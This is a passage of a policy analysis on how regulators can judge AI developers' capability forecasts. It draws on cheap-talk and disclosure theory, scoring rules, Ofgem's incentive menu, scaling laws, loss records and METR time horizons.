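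The dispute intensified on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation based on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, report that his ideas included a 60-to-90-day pause before a company could use a new model to develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. Sacks replied that such rules impose fixed costs that a big company with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot.

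Sacks has a good point about thresholds. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his objection to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP, about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ that leading models now use. A rule with that cutoff would cover companies that nobody regards as frontier companies, and more of them each year as computing gets cheaper. But Sacks had conceded in October that some ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The two men disagree less about which companies a rule should cover than their language suggests.

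Amodei has answered much of the rest. He told critics in August that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and Kahn notes his examples, such as exemptions for companies with low revenue or training spending. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) reproduces further passages from the November essay, in which Amodei writes that complying with a new law should not protect a company from liability and that states should mostly be free to go further. A company that wanted only protection from lawsuits and a single weak national rule would be unlikely to ask for this.

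The evidence favours the view that Amodei's warnings are sincere. Alexander (2026) observes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no such ties are just as worried. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This makes it unlikely that the companies invented the danger to sell products. It is much less useful for judging a specific forecast for the next 6 to 12 months, because a sincere person can still choose the most alarming version of what he believes.

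Actions that cost a developer money are better evidence of what it believes than essays are. VandeHei and Allen, citing Amodei's essay, report that Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. A company that did not believe its own warnings would be less willing to do this. But a company in the lead loses fairly little by waiting six weeks, and looking responsible has some value before a share sale, so the delay is only modest evidence.

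Sacks could be right about the proposed rules and Amodei about the forecast. The accusation of regulatory capture mostly concerns who would pay for a rule. It gives officials a good reason to write the thresholds and exemptions themselves, but it is only weak evidence that the danger will not arrive.

### What talk alone can convey

If officials can neither check a forecast nor punish a false one, the forecast is what economists call cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the speaker knows more than the listener and the two want different things, the speaker can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies.

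Jiang gives a standard numerical example. To apply it to AI, let *m* be the capability of a company's next model on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The company knows *m*, but the regulator must choose a level of preparation *y* on the same scale without knowing it. The regulator loses (*y* − *m*)², so it wants preparation to match capability. The company loses (*y* − *m* − *b*)², so it wants preparation to exceed capability by *b*, its bias.

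With a bias of 0.05, the two sides nearly agree, but the company still cannot credibly report an exact number. If the regulator believed exact reports, a company with a model at 0.40 would report 0.45. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.05, the company would add more, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the numbers.

Forecasts given as ranges can still be believed because a company can no longer exaggerate slightly. It must either name its true range or claim the next one up, which may move the regulator further than the company wants. For the ranges to be stable, a company exactly on the border between two ranges must find both equally good. This condition makes each range wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.2 in the example. Three ranges with widths *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4 fill the scale if *w* is about 0.13, which puts the borders near 0.13 and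 0.47. Four ranges would not fit, because the added widths alone (0.2, 0.4 and 0.6) would total 1.2 on a scale of length 1.

A company at the upper border, 0.47, would like preparation of 0.52. The regulator responds to a reported range with its midpoint, so the company can get about 0.30 by reporting the middle range or 0.73 by reporting the top one. Both are about 0.22 away from what it wants, so it has no reason to prefer either report.

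The talk quickly becomes less useful as bias increases. The last column, calculated from Jiang's formula, shows the regulator's average squared error as a share of what it would be with no message.

| Company's bias | Most ranges it can credibly name | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (the whole scale) | 100% |

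At 0.25 and above, the company conveys nothing, even though what it wants still rises and falls with the truth. These are the best cases. Dean (2017) notes in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides on the same model, that there is always another stable outcome in which the speaker talks at random and the listener ignores what is said.

The company in this example wants the regulator to do too much. Regulators probably worry more about a company that wants them to do too little, a case Dean works through. With a bias of 0.05, the ranges flip, with borders at 0.53 and 0.87. The company can be fairly precise when it warns of a very capable model, but its most reassuring message covers everything from 0 to 0.53. A regulator that hears "our next model will not be especially dangerous" from this company has learned little about where in the lower half the model will fall.

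Forecasts are harder to trust when the listener does not know the speaker's bias. Jiang describes a 2003 model by Morgan and Stocken in which some stock analysts are honest and others want share prices to go up. Investors can believe the analysts' bad news but not their good news, because no analyst gains from false bad news. Similarly, regulators could believe an AI company that admits to a high capability if its only possible motive for misleading them were to avoid regulation. Once officials suspect, as Sacks does, that a company might profit from alarm, they can no longer assume that such an admission is true.

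Vagueness also hurts the company. In the model, both sides do better on average when the company can name more ranges, so a developer should want arrangements that make it more credible. One such arrangement is a channel that sometimes garbles messages, which Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) show can improve communication in *Noisy talk*. They trace the idea to Myerson's example of a speaker whose carrier pigeon arrives only half the time. The speaker sends the pigeon in only one of two situations. The listener can identify that situation if the pigeon arrives, but otherwise cannot tell whether it got lost or was never sent. If the pigeon always arrived, its absence would reveal the other situation, so the speaker would send a false message to hide it. Because the pigeon might have got lost, the speaker no longer has this reason to lie.

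Blume and colleagues also cite a result from other researchers that the listener does strictly better if it can commit to letting an arbitrator decide based on the speaker's messages. For a regulator, this would mean deciding in advance how to respond to each answer and keeping to that, even when it would prefer to respond differently.

### Evidence that officials can check

A company with evidence can make its forecast much more believable than it could through cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from a family of models, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which a speaker can keep quiet but cannot lie. In those models, the speaker tends to reveal everything.

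If several developers each have a verifiable safety test result between 0 (very dangerous) and 1 (harmless), and each wants to look safe, the developer with the best result will show it. Officials then assume that the silent developers have worse results, so the best of those also gains from showing its result, and so on. Only a developer with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by showing it, so the regulator can infer that result from silence and doesn't have to force anyone to disclose.

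Officials can infer bad news from a developer's silence only if they know that every developer has a result. Otherwise, as the accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed in 1985, a company can hide bad news by staying silent, because officials cannot tell whether it has bad news or no news.

Suppose three quarters of developers have run the test, their results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those that have not run it cannot prove that. Higher results mean safer systems. Developers with results above one third then publish them, and those with lower results stay silent. Half of the silent developers have no result and would average 0.5 if tested. The other half are hiding results that average about 0.17. Officials who understand this treat every silent developer as if its result were one third, the average across both groups, so a developer with a result of 0.05 looks far safer than it is.

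A regulator is in a similar position when it does not know which internal models exist or what tests staff have run on them. If every developer had to run a particular test, none could claim to have no results, and the regulator could again treat silence as a sign of bad ones. The regulator would still need to understand the test, and disclosing the results would have to do the developer little harm. A developer that fears leaks to rivals has an innocent reason to keep quiet, and a company with bad results can give the same reason.

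Officials cannot verify a forecast about next year in this sense, but they can verify parts of its basis, such as the reserved chips, the results of small trial runs, or the date in the plan that went to the board. Jiang makes a similar distinction for ordinary companies. Lying in some formal filings has such serious consequences that one can treat the filings as truthful, but managers' earnings forecasts are closer to cheap talk because American law gives statements about the future legal protection, known as a safe harbour. California's good-faith exception and the EU Code's clause about plans being "subject to change" may well have the same effect on AI forecasts.

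### Grading forecasts and the arithmetic of shading

Regulators can also wait for the outcome and grade the forecast with a formula called a scoring rule. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one, the Brier score, in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a single yes-or-no event, it is (*r* − *y*)², where *r* is the reported probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 40% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

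A company that cares only about its Brier score, where lower is better, does best to report what it believes. If it believes an event has probability *p* and reports *r*, its expected score is (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when *r* = *p*.

AI developers care about more than their scores. Suppose a company suffers a penalty of *k* for each point of Brier score, and a burden of *c* for each unit of reported probability, because higher reports bring heavier duties. Leaving out the term it cannot change, it chooses *r* to minimise

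*k*(*r* − *p*)² + *c*·*r*.

Setting the derivative, 2*k*(*r* − *p*) + *c*, to zero gives

*r* = *p* − *c*/(2*k*).

If the company's real belief is 0.4, *c* = 0.2 and *k* = 1, it reports 0.3. Shading the report reduces the company's loss only slightly, from 0.08 to 0.07, but gives the regulator a number ten percentage points too low.

The regulator can make *k* larger. Multiplying the penalty by ten would cut the shading from ten points to one. The effect depends on the penalty's size relative to the burden, so even a large fine will have little effect if the duties, or the investors' reaction, involve much larger sums.

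If the regulator knows *c* and *k*, it can add the ten points back. This shading is less destructive than cheap talk, since higher beliefs still produce higher reports. But officials would need to know each company's motives fairly well. A company that gains from alarm has a negative *c*. With *c* = −0.2, it reports 0.5 when it believes 0.4. A report of 0.4 could therefore come from a company that believes 0.5 and wants to avoid duties, or from one that believes 0.3 and wants to impress investors.

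The correction also fails near zero. The amount of shading in the formula does not depend on *p*, but a company cannot report less than 0%. With the same numbers, companies that believe 2%, 5% and 10% all report zero. Differences in this range matter for catastrophic events, where a regulator would act very differently on 10% than on 2%.

Legal thresholds can make distorted forecasts cluster just below the threshold. Suppose a report of 30% or more triggers a fixed duty that costs the company 0.05 in the same units, and nothing else depends on the report. With *k* = 1, a company that believes the probability is anywhere from 30% to about 52% does best to report just under 30%. Officials would see many forecasts of 29% and could not tell which came from companies that believed the probability was higher.

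### Pooling forecasts

Averaging several companies' forecasts, as the EU's Signatory Taskforce has considered doing anonymously, can cancel errors that fall in opposite directions, but it doesn't remove a bias that the companies share. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening, and five developers believe the chance is 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%. If they report what they believe, their errors cancel and the average is right. If each reports a figure ten points lower than it believes, the average is 30%.

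If each company's honest error is independent and typically about ten points, the average of five forecasts has a typical random error of about 4.5 points (ten divided by the square root of five). Averaging does not reduce the ten points of shading they share. Adding a hundred more companies with the same motive would only make the wrong answer look more certain. The regulator would gain more from adding forecasters with a different motive, or none. The errors also would not be independent, since developers hire from the same pool of researchers and look at the same benchmarks.

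Anonymity lowers *c*, because no individual duty can follow from an anonymous answer, but it also lowers *k*, because nobody can grade the company. These effects work against each other, since the shading depends on the ratio between the two. The companies also still share an interest in how the pooled figure affects regulation of the whole industry. Companies would probably answer more honestly anonymously than under their own names when signed answers carry heavy duties, but the theory does not guarantee it.

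### Ofgem's menu

A regulator can try to design the payoffs so that honesty is a company's best choice even when its report affects the regulator's decision. Ofgem, which regulates energy in Britain, did this for the monopolies that run local power lines and gas pipes. Ofgem decides how much they may recover from customers, so they gain from forecasting high costs, and they know their costs better than Ofgem does. From the mid-2000s Ofgem offered them a menu it later called the Information Quality Incentive.

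The menu linked each company's forecast to a reward and to its share of any saving or overspending. The simplified version below uses invented numbers but follows the same logic. Ofgem estimates the cost at £100 million. The last three columns show the company's gain or loss, in millions of pounds, for three possible actual costs.

| Company's forecast | Fixed reward | Company's share of savings and overspending | Actual cost £100m | Actual cost £110m | Actual cost £120m |
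|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100m | 5 | 60% | **5** | −1 | −7 |
| £110m | 4 | 40% | 4 | **0** | −4 |
| £120m | 1 | 20% | 1 | −1 | **−3** |

A company that forecasts £100 million and spends £120 million gets the reward of 5 but bears 60% of the extra 20, leaving it at −7. In each column, the best result (in bold) is in the row where the forecast matches the cost. A company that expects to spend £100 million earns less by claiming £120 million, because it gives up most of its reward and most of its share of the savings. In each row, the company earns more by spending less, so it still has a reason to be efficient.

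Ofgem replaced the scheme in the price controls that began in 2021. The scheme was complicated, and companies in the previous round had spent well below their allowances, which suggests that the menu had not stopped them from forecasting too high. More fundamentally, the menu rewards honest forecasts only if companies cannot influence Ofgem's own estimate, which is £100 million in the invented example. Ofgem built its estimates partly from information that the companies submitted. In the example, a company that padded its plans enough to raise the estimate by £5 million would gain £3 million at the 60% share, and no choice of rewards within the table would prevent this. The successor scheme gave companies stronger incentives on costs that Ofgem could estimate confidently by itself and weaker ones on the rest.

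In an AI version, a developer that forecast low capability would get light duties now but a severe penalty if its model turned out to be dangerous, while one that forecast high capability would accept heavier duties and a milder penalty. To set these terms, however, the regulator would need its own estimate of the next model's abilities, which is much of the information it lacks.

### Where AI breaks the assumptions

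Ofgem also had outcomes that were easier to work with, because every company spends money every year, accountants can measure it, and the range of plausible results is narrow. Forecasts about dangerous AI abilities have few of these advantages.

The events that matter most are rare, so a developer's track record may not show that it understated their probability. If it reports a 1% chance of a disaster in each of 20 periods and the real chance is 3%, there is still a 54% probability that no disaster occurs. Even for common events, if a developer reports 30% when the real chance is 40%, it takes roughly 100 independent outcomes before the gap is about twice the random error. A company that made one forecast that could be checked every quarter would need about 25 years. Regulators could collect outcomes faster by asking for many smaller forecasts, such as scores on particular tests six months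 ahead. These would reveal general carelessness or bias, but a company might be honest in the small forecasts and distort the one that triggers a duty.

Many outcomes also arrive late. A company that discounts the future by 20% a year treats a penalty due in three years as worth about 58% of its face value. In the earlier example, this raises the shading from 10 points to about 17. By the time the outcome is known, the people who made the forecast may have left, and the regulator will already have had to decide whether to act on it.

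The scoring formula assumes that the forecaster does not affect *p*. This is the hardest assumption to defend, because a developer can postpone a training run, add or remove safeguards, or release a weaker version. A company that has predicted that a model will not have some ability before 2028 might slow down to make the forecast come true, which a regulator may welcome. It might also test less thoroughly for the ability in 2027, since its own staff usually run the tests that determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. A larger penalty for bad forecasts increases the incentive to do either.

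Governments change the outcome as well. If Amodei's warning leads companies and officials to improve their defences and no botnet appears by September 2027, a simple score would count against him, even if he was right about what would have happened otherwise. This problem affects forecasts about abilities in a controlled test less than forecasts about harm in the world. Regulators can also reduce it by attaching conditions. For instance, they could ask for the probability that a model passes a named test if the company trains it with a stated amount of compute by a stated date. If the company changes its plans, the forecast lapses and is not scored. An outside body would still have to run the test, and the regulator would have to watch for companies that change their plans at the last minute to avoid an embarrassing result.

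## Experiments and trend data: what training compute predicts

A forecast tied to a stated amount of training compute is useful only if compute is a decent guide to what a model will be able to do. It is a good guide to how well the model will predict text, which developers have forecast accurately from training runs thousands of times smaller. How well a model predicts text has always been a less reliable guide to the abilities that worry a regulator, and newer training methods have made it even less reliable.

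### Estimating the size of a training run

Outsiders can usually look up a chip's peak speed but not the speed it sustains during training. To estimate training compute, they therefore add a factor for utilisation:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI models and hardware, puts typical utilisation at 30% to 50% in its guide *Estimation*.

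Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's widely used H100, and utilisation is 40%. Ninety days is about 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds, so the total is

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The run would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about two weeks. An official unsure of the utilisation would estimate a total of 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% and 7.8 × 10²⁵ at 50%, which is close enough for most purposes.

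The number format can cause a larger error, because chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs, writes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, but multiplies it by 4.4 on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. A FLOP count doesn't reflect precision, so an outsider who guesses the wrong format could be off by that much.

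Sevilla, Heim and colleagues also explain how to calculate the number of operations from the model's design. Each connection in the model takes two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, and learning from the result takes about four more. A model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, roughly one per connection) that reads 20 trillion tokens once needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the run above. Developers now seldom publish parameter and token counts for frontier models, so outsiders mostly have to use the hardware method. A regulator that received both these counts and the hardware figures could check one estimate against the other.

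Someone who knew the size of a cluster's grid connection could also estimate its number of chips by working backwards from peak power demand. Epoch AI estimates that demand by multiplying the number of chips by the rated power of each, then by 1.82 for other computing hardware, then by a factor for cooling and other overheads. With 700-watt chips and an overhead factor of 1.2, the imaginary cluster would draw about 31 megawatts.

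Outsiders have a much harder time learning how many of a company's chips were used for a particular model. Without that number, they can try extending the historical trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute behind the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) says that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Three more years of growth at the historical rate would give 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, close to the 10²⁷ figure behind David Sacks's complaint about low thresholds.

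This seems far too high for many models. In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases much less. These included models that had advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure also covers later training stages, according to backslashN. Nesov, who had studied the question closely, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 series, which was apparently too high by a factor of about three or more. He notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

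### From compute to loss

Compute best predicts loss, a measure of a model's error at predicting text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability the model assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. The tester does this for every token in a test text and averages the results. Companies also call this average log-perplexity.

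A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how loss falls as developers make models larger and train them on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a famous one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/*D*⁰·²⁸

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain at any scale, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The table below applies the formula to four models, each with a hundred times the compute of the one above it.

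| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 200 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 2.18 |
| 50 billion | 2 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.93 |
| 500 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 |
| 5 trillion | 200 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute reduces loss by about half as much as the one before.

The larger models in the table are much bigger than any that Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit the formula, which had at most about 16 billion parameters, so small errors in the constants matter. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the data in 2024, and their constants give a loss of 1.89 for the model with 500 billion parameters, compared with 1.81 from the original constants. That difference is larger than the gain from the next hundredfold increase in compute.

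The constants also depend on the training recipe and the test text. A developer can account for this by training a series of small models with its new recipe and fitting its own curve to the results. An outsider who knew the exact size of the planned run would still have to use a curve fitted to older, published models.

A regulator needs more than a forecast of loss, even a perfect one. The formula has no term for abilities, so an official cannot work out from a predicted loss of 1.81 whether the model will be able to break into a hospital's network.

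### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is a good example of a developer using small training runs to forecast a frontier model's performance. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on some of the company's own code by fitting a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction was very accurate.

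The company also tried to predict GPT-4's programming ability, measured by how often it would solve problems from a test called HumanEval. It based the predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

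OpenAI left out the hardest problems, presumably because small models solved them too rarely to give it a trend to extend. The omission matters because regulators are often most interested in this kind of problem, a dangerous task that no current model can do.

Performance on some tasks could not be predicted. In one called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had been getting worse at this, so the trend suggested that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did far better than its predecessors. OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for various abilities before training future large models, which is very similar to what a regulator would want.

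### Why test scores are harder to forecast than loss

Part of the difficulty comes from how testers grade answers, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). If a task takes 20 steps and the model passes only by getting all of them right, steady improvement on each step looks like almost no progress followed by a sharp rise. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time passes about 1% of the time. Its pass rate rises to about 12% at 90% per step, 36% at 95% and 82% at 99%.

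Testers can remove the leap in scores by giving partial credit, which helps with forecasting because the score for single steps starts rising long before the model passes the whole test. But a regulator still has to consider the all-or-nothing result, since a hacker who gets 18 of 20 steps right has usually not broken in.

Schaeffer and colleagues described a further complication with multiple-choice tests in a 2024 paper. A model's score depends on the probability it gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one. Two models can give the right answer the same probability but score differently because one of them concentrates the remaining probability on a single wrong answer. A forecaster would have to predict how all of these probabilities change with scale.

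Forecasts of test scores sometimes work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho examined a collection of published results and found that scores improved predictably in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

Patel and Han (2026) ran into the same problem in September, in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models using public data and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Because the training data differed, they could not fairly compare the models by loss, so they used ten benchmarks instead. This made the results noisier, even though the models were tiny and the benchmarks fairly easy.

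No one has published a reliable way to predict which abilities will appear at a given loss. When OpenAI released a long record of its models' losses in November 2026, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on the chart (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

### OpenAI's loss record

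The record covers 13 models from GPT-3.5 onwards, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published it to encourage companies to adopt a common measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

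GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, which are small increases for such large differences in ability.

Most of the improvement is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten. Standard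 scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, since each further increase in compute should reduce loss by less.

A forecast depends heavily on the choice of trend line. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a company a little over five months at the recent pace and more than three years at the earlier one.

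The acceleration may reflect OpenAI catching up. Mowshowitz points out that its base models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up base-model training for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve will not last. But Pachocki thinks a similar burst of advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to those advances.

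Anthropic's figures slightly favour the catching-up explanation. The company published its own loss curve on 4 December, and according to Techkoll, METR thinks this curve also steepened in 2026, but less clearly. Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then, so the company had less to catch up on. This is weak evidence because each company tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes.

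The measurements may also be slightly inaccurate. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the same text is divided into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI admits to using only a small test text. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

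### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to OpenAI, Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026) agrees that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be straight after pretraining, but thinks it misses much of what makes the finished model capable. He gives examples of how much reinforcement learning can add.

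The table's figures come from Kaplan's article, as reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The scores are from Anthropic's version of the index described in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. On Epoch's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
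| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet the gap between their scores is larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140, also with nearly equal losses.

Compute at run time explains some of what training compute does not. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 write out long working before they answer, and they can make good use of the extra text. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how efficiently they turn extra output into better results. This could explain why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026 while two broad capability indexes did not. It is only a hypothesis, and it comes from a research note, which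 METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. On three of four measures, reasoning models jumped ahead and then improved two to three times faster than other models. A single warning signal could have misled officials. An official who tracked only OpenAI's loss would have missed the 2024 acceleration and then seen a dramatic change in 2026, while one who tracked only the test scores would have seen roughly the reverse.

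### What this does to compute thresholds

Lawmakers chose compute thresholds for sensible reasons. Belfield, who supports them, concedes that tying the rules to specific abilities would be more direct. But governments often learn about those abilities only after training, when someone may already have stolen or released the model. A compute threshold can apply before training. And because few companies can afford a large run, officials can concentrate on perhaps five to ten and leave the rest alone.

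Belfield assumes that progress will continue to come largely from more compute, and acknowledges that big algorithmic improvements would weaken his argument. Such improvements have arrived, and Patel and Han estimate that between 2019 and 2025 better data made small training runs 12 times more efficient and better model designs made them 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute needed in 2019 for the same result. At that average rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in a little over three and a half years. Patel and Han's experiments stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, so the rate for frontier models could be quite different.

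Later training makes the problem worse. The EU's guidelines count a developer's reinforcement learning towards the total, but a FLOP spent there may add far more ability than a FLOP of pretraining. The guidelines do not count compute used at run time, and the capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than raw computing power. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, inference capacity grew 4.6 times while the chips' total compute grew 2.6 times.

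According to McCandlish's disclosure, most of the Claude models released in 2026 individually fall below California's threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁶ FLOP. The law presumably still covers Anthropic if any of its larger models crossed that threshold. But a new company that used equally efficient methods could match most of this year's Claude models without coming under the law.

backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for international AI agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so a company would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to reproduce it. If those guesses are right, a threshold of 10²⁶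 FLOP would cover such a model today but probably not in a year or two.

Governments could lower the compute thresholds as methods improve, but this would cover more small companies whose models are harmless, which was Sacks's objection. Or they could set thresholds by loss, since loss reflects efficiency gains that a FLOP count doesn't. Pachocki proposes common limits based on loss and other measurements. Companies would not cross these limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute alone.

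oaoage summarises Kaplan's good objections to relying on loss. Developers can shift the measured loss by changing the training schedule or the test format, and a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica notes Anthropic's warning that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A more basic problem for regulators is that outsiders can at least roughly estimate a company's compute from its chips and electricity, but cannot estimate the loss of a model they have never run.

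A compute threshold is useful for deciding which companies have to answer regulators' questions, but it is a poor predictor of what their models will be able to do. A model below the threshold is not necessarily safe.

### Time horizons

METR measures abilities more directly, in units that a non-specialist can understand. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed. Then it gives each task to the model six times, checks whether the model cheated, and fits a curve relating success to task length. The curve has the form

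*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and β is how sharply success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have a 90% chance on a typical three-hour task and a 14% chance on one of 167 hours.

Individual tasks vary more than the curve suggests. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

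METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring and require no knowledge of a particular workplace, so a one-week horizon would not mean that a model could replace an employee for a week. Models do worse on messier work. In November, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

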